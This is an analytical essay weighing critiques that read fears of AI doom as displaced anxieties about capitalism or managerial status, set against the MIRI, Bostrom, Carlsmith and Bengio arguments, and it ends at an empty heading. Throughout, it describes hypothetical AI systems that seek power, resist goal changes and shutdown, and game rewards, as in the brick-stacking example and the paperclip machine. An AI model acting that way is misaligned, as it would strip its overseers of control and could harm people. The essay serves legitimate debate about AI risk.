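# Critiques of AI doom as an expression of capital's interests and managers' anxiety

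## What it means to call a fear of AI an expression of economic interest

The doom narrative is the claim that artificial intelligence may one day escape human control and kill humanity or permanently strip it of power. Some of the people who build AI, and many who study it, hold this view. Most of the argument about it concerns how capable the machines will become, what goals they will have, and whether anyone could switch them off. A smaller number of critics think the economic position and interests of the people who are afraid explain the fear better than the machines do. The science fiction writer Ted Chiang reads runaway AI as a picture of runaway capitalism, and Hagen Blix and Ingeborg Glimmer, in their book *Why We Fear AI*, take superintelligence to stand for capital. Other critics think warnings of extinction help AI companies sell their products.

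Judging such explanations takes some acquaintance with the argument for doom, since a fear that rests on good reasons needs little further explaining.

### The argument for doom

*The Problem* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), is one of the bluntest statements of the case for fearing AI. MIRI has spent two decades on the technical side of controlling advanced AI. The institute wants a worldwide ban on building superintelligence, AI that far surpasses people in every ability.

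The argument starts from how engineers make AI systems. They run a training process that keeps whatever internal machinery scores well, rather than writing goals into the software, and they don't know in any detail what that machinery aims at. MIRI compares this to natural selection, which selected only for reproduction but left humans with a taste for sugar and fat. That taste served them well until somebody invented junk food. An AI system could likewise do what its makers want throughout training and then turn out to aim at something else in new circumstances. There are already small cases of systems learning the wrong goal. The philosopher Thorstad (2026) recounts one in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*. Researchers wanted a system to stack a red toy brick on a blue one, but they rewarded it for the height of the red brick's top, so it learned to stand the red brick on end.

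Almost any goal is easier to reach with more money, computing power and influence, and a system can't reach any goal once someone switches it off. Agents with very different final aims therefore have reason to seek the same means, which philosophers call instrumental convergence. The chess program Stockfish takes its opponent's pieces without hatred, because that helps it win, and MIRI expects a superintelligence with an unintended goal to deal with human obstacles in the same way.

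The last step is that a capable enough system succeeds. MIRI asks readers to imagine at least a small nation of brilliant scientists working around the clock at ten thousand times human speed, and compares the contest to a modern army fighting one from the eleventh century. Its research leaders put the chance of extinction above 90 per cent if governments do not act. Geoffrey Hinton, one of the most cited scientists in the field, has given estimates of 10 per cent within twenty years on one occasion and more than half on another.

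The standard illustration comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003). He imagines a well-meaning team of programmers who make a mistake in a superintelligence's goal system, so that its top goal is to manufacture paperclips. It resists every attempt to change that goal and turns first the Earth and then growing portions of space into paperclip factories. Neither the programmers nor the machine is malicious. The goal is deliberately silly, because the danger comes from a machine competently pursuing any goal that leaves people out.

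Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, divided the argument into six premises so that readers could dispute them one at a time. The premises are that, by 2070, (1) it will be possible and affordable to build powerful AI systems that act on their own plans; (2) there will be strong incentives to do so; (3) it will be much harder to build systems with the intended goals than systems that merely look good enough to deploy; (4) some of the faulty systems will seek power over people; (5) this will scale up until humanity has lost all control; and (6) that loss will be an existential catastrophe.

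Thorstad disputes the step from "power would be useful" to "the system will take it". Money would help with most of his own projects, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. The doom argument requires AI systems so indifferent to everything else that they would accept disempowering all of humanity, and Thorstad finds that neither the informal arguments nor the best-known mathematical theorems establish such indifference. He also asked the language model GPT-4o whether it would give every living person tumours to speed up cancer research, and it refused for sensible reasons. This is weak evidence. MIRI's general answer to it is that a system can pass an ethics test without having the values being tested, and that a model's replies in conversation are a poor guide to what it would do with real power. Thorstad's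 main point still holds, though, because those who assert such extreme indifference have the burden of showing it.

So far, both sides have argued about premises without considering anyone's economic interests. The economic critics discuss those interests instead, and they need a vocabulary for that.

### Capital, class and oversight work

Capital consists of assets, such as money, tools and hired labour, that their owner uses to gain more assets. A baker's profits become capital if she spends them on a second oven to earn more, rather than on a holiday. Critics often also use the word to mean a pressure to keep expanding that no single baker chose. She feels this pressure when she buys a third oven because the bakery across the street has bought one too.

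Many of the critics draw on the Marxist tradition, in which the basic division is between people who own the means of production and people who have to sell their labour to them. Buchanan and Levinson (2025), in *Theories of Ideology*, explain another Marxist idea, commodity fetishism, which is the habit of crediting things with powers and value that really come from human labour. Someone who thinks the public credits software with a power that belongs to its owners is extending that idea to AI.

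A division into two classes leaves out many people, including nearly everyone who worries professionally about AI. Barbara and John Ehrenreich (1977), in *The professional-managerial class*, proposed a class for them. They held that the members of any class must share both a common relation to the economic foundations of society and a social life, with similar schooling, habits and beliefs. They defined the professional-managerial class as salaried mental workers who own no means of production and whose main function is to keep capitalist culture and class relations going. Teachers and advertising writers do this openly, while engineers and middle managers do it inside the workplace, where, from the early twentieth century on, "scientific" management took from workers the knowledge of how to do their jobs. The Ehrenreichs' very crude estimate put 20 to 25 per cent of the United States population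 in this class, about fifty million people, compared with 65 to 70 per cent in the working class and one or two per cent in the ruling class.

Oversight work is a narrower category, consisting of watching, judging and directing the work of others. The sociologist Erik Olin Wright, as EBSCO's *Contradictory Class Locations* summarises him, placed managers and supervisors between the classes because they control labour without owning the means of production. Oversight work only partly overlaps with the professional-managerial class, since an advertising writer may supervise nobody, while a warehouse shift leader without a degree supervises all day. Job titles do not reliably show who does oversight work either. The Ehrenreichs give the example of a registered nurse, who may spend her shifts on menial bedside tasks or may direct hundreds of other nurses. They also warn that class describes societies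 and stops being useful when someone expects it to predict every individual, which applies to every class explanation of a belief.

### Substitution, position and usefulness

Economic explanations of the fear come in kinds that are easy to run together, and evidence against one kind can leave another untouched.

The substitution claim holds that people who say they fear AI really fear capital or capitalism. A firm under competitive pressure does look something like Bostrom's machine, since it pursues a single quantity and no one person can tell it to stop. If the claim is right, the fear should be strongest among people who feel that pressure directly, such as the founders and staff of firms in a race. It should rise more in response to takeovers, layoffs and crashes than to laboratory results. It should also ease when people imagine the same system in public hands.

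MIRI's stated position is hard to square with the claim that fear of AI is displaced economic fear. Its writers hold that superintelligence would kill everyone whether a private company or a military built it, in a democracy or a dictatorship, and they ask for a halt rather than a different owner. A defender of the claim can answer that people with a displaced fear don't recognize what they are really afraid of. But if nothing those people say or do could count against the claim, it no longer predicts anything. The resemblance between firms and paperclip machines is also weaker evidence than it seems, because anything that pursues one quantity hard enough will gather resources and resist interference. The doom argument starts from that same premise, so the resemblance should appear whether or not the machine is possible. Bostrom distinguished the two from the start, writing in 2003 that corporations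 are not superintelligences because they are too loosely integrated to count as intellects and do many things worse than a single person.

According to the position claim, a person's place in the hierarchy of work explains which kind of AI they fear and why. Surveys can test this fairly directly. People who oversee others should fear a machine that judges and commands. The people they oversee should fear software that monitors or replaces them, and should see a disobedient superintelligence as a remote threat. Managers' fear should rise as software learns to do their work, and the remedies they propose should keep human judgment in charge, which would also protect their jobs. The claim would be weakened if fear of extinction were equally strong in all occupations, or strongest among people who supervise nobody.

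Professional insecurity was well under way before chatbots arrived, so anyone making the position claim has to explain why it came to focus on AI. Ehrenreich and Ehrenreich's *Death of a Yuppie Dream* looks back on the professional-managerial class from the years after Occupy Wall Street, and its emblematic figure is a recent graduate with heavy debts and part-time work at little more than the minimum wage. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024), in *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural*, record a simpler variant among researchers who study present harms such as biased algorithms, which is that elites dwell on extinction because other AI harms will mostly fall on someone else. That variant predicts instead that comfort drives the fear, whether or not the comfortable person supervises anybody.

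The usefulness claim is that the doom narrative spreads because it benefits the firms or people who repeat it. Many beliefs benefit someone without spreading for that reason. *The Demand and Supply of False Consciousness*, a paper on ideology in general, argues that critics who trace a dominant belief to the interests of the ruling class must still explain how it came to dominate. A usable version of the claim would predict that warnings come loudest from people with something to sell, that they cluster around fundraising and legislation, and that firms drop the theme once it begins to cost them money or bring binding rules. Warnings from people who lose by giving them would count against the claim, as would attempts by firms to keep the subject quiet.

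Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, tested a related charge, that talk of extinction serves technology companies by distracting from present harms. They found no evidence that such talk had caused the surge in AI investment, and argue that a simpler explanation is that ChatGPT caused both the investment and the worry. They cite a complaint by OpenAI whistleblowers, who alleged that the company's agreements kept staff from alerting regulators to safety risks, which would be odd if the company profited from alarm. They also note that tobacco and energy executives usually played risks down. The tobacco comparison is weaker than it looks, because being deadly makes a cigarette a worse product, while a program that could overpower humanity would have to be extremely capable, and capability is what AI companies sell.

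Who benefits from the narrative also depends on what people conclude from it. MIRI concludes that nobody should build superintelligence. In 2003, Bostrom concluded that humanity should build it as soon as possible, with great care, because it could help against other dangers. A company could use Bostrom's conclusion to attract investors.

### When the cause of a belief counts against it

Even if one of these claims is true, AI may still be just as dangerous. Rejecting a belief merely because of where it came from is called the genetic fallacy, a term that the Blog of the APA's *Why the genetic fallacy is not a fallacy* (2021) credits to the philosophers Morris Cohen and Ernest Nagel. In *When Is Genetic Reasoning Not Fallacious?*, Klement (2002) gives the example of a politician who takes a position on gun control only because a study shows that her constituents would not otherwise elect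 her. Her motive is poor, but it isn't evidence for or against the policy. Similarly, an executive who warns of extinction to raise his company's valuation may be cynical and still be correct.

A more careful form of the criticism does carry weight. Kahane (2011), in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments*, sets out its structure in two premises:

- Some cause X explains why a person believes a claim.
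- X is "off track", meaning that it does not respond to whether the claim is true.

The person's belief is therefore unjustified. Kahane gives the example of a doting mother who admires whatever her son does and would admire the opposite just as much. She would believe in his merits whether or not he had them, so her belief is not evidence that he does.

Critics usually supply less than the first premise requires. Every belief has some causes that have nothing to do with its truth. Einstein might never have taken up physics had he been a better musician, but that doesn't count against relativity. The premise requires a cause that leaves no room for evidence to influence the belief. In the case of AI, critics would have to show that a worried engineer would have been just as worried if training methods reliably produced the intended goals. Even then, the engineer might have begun in anxiety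 and later found good reasons that now sustain the belief.

A successful debunking argument shows that someone is not entitled to a belief, but it never shows that the belief is false. Klement points out that, for that, the process behind the belief would have to produce falsehoods much more often than truths. Wishful thinking is not that unreliable, and there is no obvious reason to suppose that managerial anxiety is.

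Economic explanations can weaken a claim when readers accept it on somebody's word. Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder and a leading voice for the doom argument, accepts this principle in his essay *The Genetic Fallacy*, where he says that people trust a chess computer's move because they understand the process that produced it, and that trust in an expert works similarly. A reader can check the reasoning about shutdown and resources without knowing who wrote it, but Hinton's estimate of 10 per cent, or the 90 per cent of MIRI's leaders, is much harder to check. Such figures rely on judgment, and if a person's interests shaped that judgment, the figure deserves less weight. That could remove most of the worry for a reader who had no other reason to worry.

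The same test applies to people who gain by dismissing the danger. *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) compares MIRI's text with the manifesto of Marc Andreessen, a technology investor who treats regulation as an obstacle to progress and dismisses cautious critics as Luddites or communists. An investor in technology companies stands to gain from light regulation. Nick Clegg was Meta's president of global affairs when he voiced scepticism about speculative predictions and urged attention to current problems. These interests don't make either man wrong. Researchers have interests too. Uuk, who co-wrote a defence of talk of extinction against the charge of distraction, works at the Future of Life Institute, which in 2023 called for a pause in training the most powerful systems. That affiliation justifies checking his evidence but not ignoring it.

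The economic critics are themselves part of the economy. Buchanan and Levinson raise this as a problem for anyone who explains other people's beliefs by ideology, because the critic lives in the same society and must explain why ideology hasn't distorted his own beliefs. Most academics and journalists are salaried mental workers, so by the Ehrenreichs' definition they belong to the same class as the engineers whose fears they interpret.

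## Ted Chiang's reading of runaway AI as runaway capitalism

The best-known version of the substitution claim comes from Ted Chiang, who has won four Hugo and four Nebula awards for his science fiction and has also freelanced as a technical writer. In December 2017 BuzzFeed News published his essay for a series on the forces that shaped the year. He wanted to explain why a surprising number of technologists took seriously a story most people find absurd.

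### The strawberry machine and the start-up

Chiang (2017), in *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear*, takes his example of runaway AI from Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX. Musk had told American state governors that summer that AI was a fundamental risk to civilisation, and he had described to a magazine a version of Bostrom's paperclip machine that picks strawberries. As the AI redesigns itself to pick more, it concludes that the best way to raise output is to destroy civilisation and cover the Earth in strawberry fields.

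Chiang thinks technologists believe the story because they already know technology companies that behave this way. In his view, the strawberry machine does what every start-up would like to do: it grows exponentially and destroys its competitors until it has a monopoly. It acts without permission, and the people who imagine it assume that nobody could switch it off. Chiang compares this with an internet industry that had gone almost entirely unregulated for two decades. One of his examples is Uber, which wanted more drivers with new cars, so it persuaded people with bad credit to take out car loans and deducted the payments from their earnings.

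Chiang says the idea of superintelligence is so vague that one could picture a benevolent genie, or a mathematician who only proves theorems, just as well as a ruthless monopolist. Silicon Valley pictured the monopolist, and Chiang concludes that its capitalists "unconsciously created a devil in their own image".

Chiang also argues that these imaginary AIs lack insight, in the psychologist's sense of recognising one's own condition, as when a mentally ill person knows that he is ill. He used to find it odd that they could solve problems beyond any human and yet never step back and ask whether their current course is a good idea, as most adults have done. Then he realised that corporations already behave this way. Executives can presumably reflect as well as anyone, he says, but capitalism doesn't reward them for it.

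This comparison helps Chiang's case less than he supposes. He objected to the doom story that nothing so clever could be so blind, but his own example of a company shows that something can be both. The doom argument doesn't depend on an inability to reflect, so it wouldn't help him to reply that a company is blind only because its incentives override the people inside it. A person who reflects on a goal can weigh it against other things she cares about, but a machine whose only goal is strawberries has nothing else to weigh, so it will conclude every time that more strawberries would be better.

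Chiang thinks fears of runaway AI are probably genuine and come from an inability "to conceive of moderation as a virtue". In his view, Musk and Bill Gates expect a superintelligence to stop at nothing because they stopped at nothing themselves. He rejects the theory that Google and Facebook spread alarm to distract people from the sale of their data, because Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's head, is complacent about AI. But Zuckerberg's complacency is also a problem for Chiang's own explanation, because Zuckerberg ran Facebook when its motto was "Move fast and break things", an attitude Chiang offers as a blueprint for an AI that destroys civilisation.

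The essay is strongest on the proposal to make superintelligent AI "friendly", meaning that its goals would match human goals. Chiang finds this ironic, because society did nothing to make Facebook's and Amazon's goals match the public good. He suspects that friendly AI is more fun to think about than industry regulation. His remedy is mild, since he asks companies only to recognize that market share is no reason to ignore everything else, not to abandon capitalism completely.

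That remedy suits a problem caused by executives' attitudes better than one caused by pressure from investors. An interview in Salon (2026) explains that investors pay more for shares in a growing company because a share is a claim on future earnings, and that when growth stops, they revalue the shares at a tiny fraction of the old price. An executive who woke up in Chiang's sense would still face that pressure.

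### Corporations as slow AI

The British novelist Charles Stross made a parallel argument the same month, in a keynote speech to the Chaos Communication Congress, a gathering of hackers in Leipzig. The published text, *Dude, you broke the future!* (Stross, 2018), describes corporations as "very old, very slow AIs" and so dates the arrival of artificial intelligence to some time between 1553 and 1844, when Britain began to let anyone register a company for a fee. The law treats corporations as persons, they pursue goals, and they replace their employees, even a chief executive who damages the company, much as a body replaces its cells.

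Stross applies instrumental convergence, an idea from the doom argument, to companies. Musk's companies have different goals, since SpaceX puts payloads into orbit and Tesla makes electric cars, but each has to bring in revenue or it will go bust or be taken over by a bigger company. Firms usually get revenue by selling things, and sometimes by lobbying for rules that send money their way. Stross's main example is the car. He says carmakers amount to a paperclip machine only together with the oil, road-building and insurance industries, and that this system kills about one and a quarter million people a year as a side effect of selling cars.

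The car is also an example of partial control. Cars lacked standard seat belts in the 1950s and crumple zones in the 1970s, and Stross credits regulation with the change. He thinks regulation fails when former industry insiders run the regulator, or when technology changes faster than the law. The European Union's rule on cookie notices, for instance, came in 2011 but would have been a good idea in the mid-1990s. He also concedes that real firms, unlike the paperclip machine, have several agendas at once, including the wishes of whoever is in charge. By his figures, a typical company in the S&P 500, an index of large American firms, lasted sixty years in the 1950s and lasts less than twenty now, which is shorter than one would expect of a machine bent on its own survival.

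Stross calls Musk's alarm "mirror-blind", but he mainly wants to use the history of companies to predict what software will do in a world that companies have shaped. He sees little sign of human-like, self-directed AI. The writer Cory Doctorow put the psychological reading most directly in a summary of the talk for Boing Boing (2017), where he wrote that captains of industry project onto computers their fear of the businesses "they nominally command".

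Chiang thinks founders fear AI because they see their own ruthlessness in it, while Doctorow thinks it's because they sense that they don't control their companies. If Chiang is right, the most aggressive founders should be the most frightened, whereas if Doctorow is right, it should be those who have lost control to their shareholders. Neither writer tested this by comparing frightened founders with calm ones.

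### From the billionaires' fear to everyone's

Chiang made a much broader claim in *The Author Behind 'Arrival' Doesn't Fear AI*, a March 2021 interview with the New York Times journalist Ezra Klein. Klein said that many technologists and philosophers worried that a superintelligent AI was "going to kill us all", and asked what the worry reflected. Chiang answered that most fears about AI, like most fears about any technology, come down to fear of "how capitalism will use technology against us".

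He supported this with a thought experiment in which the whole world ran on the principles of Denmark or another Scandinavian country, with universal health care, child care for everyone, and perhaps free college and some form of basic income. Chiang thinks people would then worry much less about a new technology, because they fear that corporations will use it to cut costs by laying them off. He says the technology isn't fundamentally about putting people out of work, and that the pressure to reduce costs comes from capitalism.

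Chiang's essay and interview sound alike, but he is explaining different fears in them. In 2017 he was writing about billionaires, who he thought had projected themselves onto AI and mistaken the result for a threat. In 2021 he is talking about everyone who works for a living, and he thinks their fear is not projection and that they are broadly right about what threatens them. A call-centre worker who says that AI will take her job would probably agree at once that her employer will be the one to dismiss her, so Chiang is hardly uncovering a hidden meaning.

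His examples are also all about work and income, whereas Klein had asked about death. A Danish safety net makes losing a job much easier to bear, but it wouldn't protect anyone from a superintelligence. MIRI's writers expect superintelligence to kill everyone whoever owns it, so they would give the same warning in Denmark. Chiang did say only "most fears", and he allowed that technology would not suddenly become benign in his Scandinavian world. On that reading, he may well be right about most people's fear of AI without having addressed the fear that Klein raised.

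Elsewhere in the interview, Chiang challenged the doom argument directly. He argued that the frightening scenarios assume a jump from software with no intelligence to software that is superintelligent and has a will of its own. He expected a slow climb instead. Software was then simpler than an amoeba, he said, and would in time become comparable to an ant, then a mouse, a dog and a chimpanzee, so for a long while people would be the ones inflicting suffering on machines. If this argument held, it would matter more than anything he says about capitalism, but it has not held up well. Within a few years, programs could write essays and software without having first gone through a stage much like a mouse's intelligence.

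Chiang's position shifted again in the essay *Will A.I. Become the New McKinsey?* (2023). There he is "not very convinced" that AI might develop goals of its own and stop people from turning it off, and the doomsday he describes is one of "A.I.-supercharged corporations destroying the environment and the working class". He later told Princeton's Center for Digital Humanities, in *The Incompatibilities Between Generative AI and Art*, that capitalism's goal is "to turn the entire world into a widget factory", with AI as a powerful tool for doing so. This gives capitalism the role of the paperclip machine. By now, though, he treats capitalism as a rival danger to rogue AI rather than as what the fear of AI is really about. Ranking one danger above the other requires evidence about both, and Chiang discusses his doubts about rogue AI only briefly.

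### Alexander's reply

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and widely read blogger, answered the BuzzFeed essay in January 2018 with *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers*. Alexander (2018) accepts the likeness between corporations and superintelligences and explains it by describing both as optimisers, meaning processes that push relentlessly towards one outcome, as evolution pushes towards reproduction and politics towards electability. Facebook in a sense "knows" that people enjoy friendships offline, because it consists of people who know it, but it has no incentive to act on this. A future superintelligence might likewise understand what humans value and not care.

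He rejects using the likeness as evidence that the fear is absurd. People call the Pentagon's budget a black hole, but when astronomers were still unsure whether black holes existed, nobody thought the budget had any bearing on the question. The argument is even worse when the two things share a mechanism. A fusion power plant would resemble a star in many ways, but it would be strange to conclude that stars are the real fusion plants and that engineers will therefore never build one.

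Alexander is wary of the charge of projection for professional reasons. He describes amateur therapists who hear a patient say that her husband hates their children, decide that she unconsciously hates them herself, and are shocked when the husband turns out to be abusing the children. He argues that looking for resemblances will produce a plausible story about anything, and illustrates this with a parody in which superstar physicists like Einstein draw all the university's money away from the humanities, and so imagine stars that suck in everything around them.

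Alexander also says that Chiang has the history wrong. By his account, the theory came from Bostrom, at Oxford, and from Yudkowsky, who he thinks was living in Chicago at the time. AI scientists around the world brought it to public notice, and the philosopher David Chalmers and the physicist Stephen Hawking endorsed it before the technology tycoons did. He adds that nobody thinks Hollywood celebrities who speak out about global warming are projecting Hollywood's ugly record of harassment onto the climate.

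Several readers replied under the post that Alexander had missed the point, because Chiang was writing about the dangers of capitalism and used AI only as a way to examine them. That is true of most of the essay, but in one passage Chiang says that the fears being genuine doesn't mean the threat is real, and then says what the fears reflect instead. Alexander's objection applies to that passage, because Chiang explains what causes the belief instead of addressing the reasons for it.

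The historical objection weakens Chiang's argument less. It counts against the claim that Silicon Valley invented the idea of runaway AI, and fears of rebellious machines are older than Silicon Valley in any case. But Chiang acknowledged that doomsayers had been issuing such warnings for some time, and he set out to explain why technologists believed them. A culture can adopt an idea from elsewhere because the idea suits it. If Chiang defended his explanation this way, however, he would need another one for the philosophers and scientists who had no start-up of their own to project onto AI.

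The Hollywood comparison is less fair than Alexander suggests. He says the only difference between the two cases is that readers already accept global warming. That difference is large, because they accept it on the basis of measurements. In January 2018 the case for AI doom rested mainly on reasoning about machines that nobody had built, and readers who couldn't assess that reasoning had to take someone's word for it. Chiang's suspicion can justify giving less weight to Musk's opinion, but not to Bostrom's argument.

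The post itself contains very little of that argument. Alexander told one commenter that he would answer an argument about AI itself if Chiang made one, and pointed to an explainer he had already written. The commenter thought Chiang had made one by remarking that a superintelligence could as easily be a mathematician who only proves theorems. Another reader answered that a machine whose only goal was proving theorems would, if it had the power, rebuild the atoms of human bodies into more of its own brain to prove better ones.

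### Profit as one goal among many

The theorem-prover isn't selling anything, and neither are the AIs in several of the examples that Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the methods behind current AI, gives in *How Rogue AIs may Arise* (2023). In one, an AI asked to fix climate change designs a virus that kills much of humanity, because people are the main obstacle. In another, a military AI ordered to destroy the enemy's computer networks decides that it needs more data and experience, and treats humans as obstacles. The reasoning from a badly chosen goal to a grab for resources doesn't involve a market at any step.

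States, like companies, are artificial agents that outgrow their members. The political scientist David Runciman compares the state to a general AI with many functions and the corporation to a narrow one, according to a review of his book excerpted in Slashdot's *Maybe We Already Have Runaway Machines*. States don't exist to make a profit, and only they have nuclear weapons. Profit-seeking therefore looks like one of many kinds of single-minded pursuit, and the doom argument concerns all of them. Competition for profit may still affect who builds a dangerous machine and how carelessly, but military rivalry could do the same.

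If the likeness holds, it should make anyone who accepts Chiang's account of companies more worried about AI. Bengio uses the same likeness, which Chiang raised in an ironic remark about Facebook and Amazon, as a premise of the doom argument. He argues that society wants corporations to provide useful goods and services without doing harm. Since it is hard to give a firm that instruction directly, the law substitutes a measurable goal, roughly "maximise profit while respecting laws". Firms find ways to meet this goal that defeat its purpose. They pollute and pay the fine when that is cheaper than stopping, and they lobby to change the rules that define their task. Bengio asks readers to imagine AI systems that are smarter than the largest corporations and can act without any humans.

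The likeness between AI and corporations can also count against the doom argument. In AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), Katja Grace reruns that argument with the word "corporation" in place of "AI". Corporations pursue goals, nobody knows how to give them exactly the goals that humans have, and they can do things far beyond any individual. By the same reasoning, they should take control of the future away from humanity. People see problems with corporations but don't generally expect them to end the world. Grace concludes that the argument either proves too much or needs extra premises to separate the two cases. She suggests that corporations might differ because they are made of humans who can rein them in somewhat, or because they aren't smart or coherent enough.

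Those differences are substantial. AISafety.info, an introductory site on AI risk, applies Bostrom's distinction between minds that are superior in speed, in quality, or through the combined work of many members. Corporations come closest to the collective kind, and only in a limited sense. Thousands of engineers can design an airliner that none of them could design alone, but a board of directors thinks no faster than the people on it. A company that set out to turn its staff into paperclips would also need them to carry out the plan. The systems Bengio imagines lack these restraints, which answers Grace's challenge but also limits how much he can learn from companies. If the people inside a firm keep it from causing a catastrophe, we can't learn from its record what would happen without them.

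The analogy therefore supports some of the premises in Carlsmith's chain better than others. The history of corporations is decent evidence that it is hard to give a powerful system the goal one wants, and that a system with a slightly wrong goal will try to influence the people who set the rules. It is no evidence that such a system goes on to defeat everyone. Companies have long tried to escape their regulators and often succeed for a while, but carmakers were eventually required to install seat belts.

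## "Why We Fear AI" and the claim that superintelligence stands for capital

In 2017 Chiang explained the fears of billionaires, and in 2021 he explained the fears of everyone who works for a living, but he never said how the two fit together. Blix and Glimmer (2025) take up that question in *Why We Fear AI*, a book-length version of the substitution claim. They quote his remark that most fears of AI are fears of capitalism, and argue that if he is right, Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, can't share the fears of the American dockworkers who went on strike over automation in 2024. Schmidt or somebody like him is likely to be the one using the technology against the dockworkers.

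Hagen Blix is a cognitive scientist in New York, and Ingeborg Glimmer does machine-learning research for industry in Germany. They accept much of the cynical view that companies stoke fear to sell AI. But that view only explains why companies tell the story, and Blix and Glimmer want to know why it also grips people who have nothing to sell. They give their answer in a short first chapter, as a suspicion to explore in the rest of the book.

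### From the oil well to the paperclip machine

The chapter begins with climate change. Humanity has gained the power to change the climate and seems to have lost the power not to, although hardly anyone chose this. Blix and Glimmer compare it to the tale of the sorcerer's apprentice, who enchants some brooms to carry water and then can't make them stop. They write as essayists and don't number their premises, but the argument has six steps:

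1. A machine that someone owns as capital has to make a profit. An oil well as a tool *can* extract oil, while an oil well as capital *must*.
2. This pressure acts like a will, although it belongs to nobody. A chief executive who delivers too little profit loses her job, and a company that does so loses its market share, so the people who seem to be in charge are not free to want anything else.
3. People can hardly think of a will without a person who has it. They go on assuming that somebody is in charge even when they know better.
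4. People can hardly read a text without imagining an author who meant something by it.
5. People picture future technology by extending what they already know, and the only technology they have known to move by itself is technology that runs for profit.
6. When machines start to produce language, people therefore merge the missing owner of the will and the missing author of the text into one imagined mind, and they suppose that this mind wants what capital seems to want.

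Blix and Glimmer conclude that people who speculate about superintelligence are often really speculating about AI as capital.

The third step comes from the cultural critic Mark Fisher, who called the "centerlessness" of global capitalism "radically unthinkable". Blix and Glimmer add that the law requires people to pretend that a center exists, since it treats corporations as persons, and the United States Supreme Court ruled in 2010 that corporations have a right to free speech.

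For its fourth step, *Why We Fear AI* relies on *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a paper about the risks of language models by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and two co-authors. When someone at dinner asks whether you can pass the salt, you work out that they want it. Bender and her co-authors argue that people also look for an intention behind a chatbot's output, although the program only assembled it to resemble the text that people usually write.

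Blix and Glimmer find the merged mind in Bostrom's paperclip story, which they read as a version of the sorcerer's apprentice set in a factory. They think a story about a machine that turns the whole Earth into a product should make people think about production for profit, but the people who tell it blame the machine's intelligence.

### Marx's money that moves by itself

The idea that capital has something like a will of its own is much older than computers. Marx, in *Capital Volume One*, arrived at it by comparing two ways of using money. A peasant sells corn for £3 and buys clothes with the money. Marx writes this as C–M–C, for commodity, money, commodity, and it ends when the peasant has the clothes he wanted. A merchant buys cotton for £100 and sells it for £110. Marx writes this as

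M–C–M′, where M′ = M + ΔM.

ΔM is the extra £10, which Marx calls surplus value. Without it the exercise would be absurd, since the merchant would only have swapped £100 for £100. But he has no particular reason to stop at £110, which he can use to buy more cotton just as he used the first £100. If he spends it on clothes, it stops being capital. Marx concludes that the circulation of capital has no limits.

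Marx describes value in this circuit as having "a motion of its own", and the capitalist as "capital personified and endowed with consciousness and a will". But he says that someone acts as a capitalist only in so far as getting richer is his sole motive. A merchant who retires to grow roses is no longer a capitalist, so he doesn't refute Marx. Blix and Glimmer build the same condition into their definition when they write that capital which stops growing stops being capital. That part of their first step is therefore true by definition, and it isn't evidence of how often real owners settle for less.

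The theorist Moishe Postone went further and treated capital as the main subject of Marx's book, a process that dominates people without any person doing the dominating. Jackson reports in *Lebowitz, Lukács and Postone* that critics objected that this gives class struggle no part in how capitalism works. Marx's own chapter on the working day describes how the workers' movement and the factory inspectors together won legal limits on factory hours, even though the will of capital, if it has one, was for longer hours. Jackson also discusses Michael Lebowitz, who points out that workers follow the other circuit, selling their labour for money to buy what they need. Endless growth is therefore not the purpose of most people's own economic lives, and they encounter it as somebody else's purpose.

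Marx's formula also shows where the paperclip comparison fits badly. In M–C–M′ the paperclips are the C in the middle, and the manufacturer wants them only because someone will pay for them. He would go bankrupt if he destroyed his customers to make more paperclips. Bostrom's machine sells nothing and is built to maximize the clips themselves, so it is more like a peasant who wants clothes to wear, but without limit. Blix and Glimmer could answer that the oil industry is also wrecking things it depends on, so firms may well destroy their customers without meaning to. That danger is real, but nobody in particular plans the damage, whereas the doom argument is about a machine that plans well and carries out its plan.

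### One story for several classes

In his BuzzFeed essay, Chiang told technologists that the threat they saw in AI was a reflection of themselves. Blix and Glimmer ask why people who are nothing like Elon Musk also find that threat familiar. They argue that everyone lives under the pressure to make a profit but feels it differently depending on their class. A chief executive may experience it as her own ambition. An AI researcher who worries about being fired for discussing risks feels it working against him, even though his expertise earns him his salary. His worry recalls Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, who co-wrote the *Stochastic Parrots* paper and lost their jobs at Google in the months before its publication. Someone in a menial job experiences the pressure simply as the opposite of freedom. A bookseller's description of the book adds that, for Blix and Glimmer, a machine uprising can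 represent both revolution and the workers' own tools returning as an oppressive power.

This treats frightened people more generously than Chiang's essay does. It presents the doom narrative as a garbled account of something they have lived through, and Blix and Glimmer think the narrative can clarify as well as mislead. But they still take it to be false, and the six steps don't establish that. Blix and Glimmer assume it in the introduction, where they describe machine learning as a set of statistical techniques that yields useful tools, "hardly the stuff of nightmares". They say nobody minds the talking computer in *Star Trek*, so the fear must come from something other than the technology.

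The whole argument depends on this assumption. If the technology gave people good reason to be afraid, capitalism would have much less left to explain. The *Star Trek* example doesn't help much, because that computer only acts on orders. MIRI's writers worry that engineers can't choose what a capable system aims at, not that machines can talk. Blix and Glimmer's first chapter doesn't discuss the problem of choosing aims. Villarreal (2025), in *Pre-Digestion of the Status Quo*, complains that the book as a whole never takes the safety arguments seriously, although the people who make them have produced a great many essays and videos. He writes for the left-wing magazine Cosmonaut and recommends the book to readers who want to know what the left thinks about AI, so his complaint doesn't come from hostility to its politics.

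Bringing in class also makes the theory harder to test. If every class has its own reason to find the same story gripping, then the theory fits fear in any class or in all of them. Later in the book, Blix and Glimmer make a more testable claim about professionals who dread automated supervision.

### Can capitalists disobey capital?

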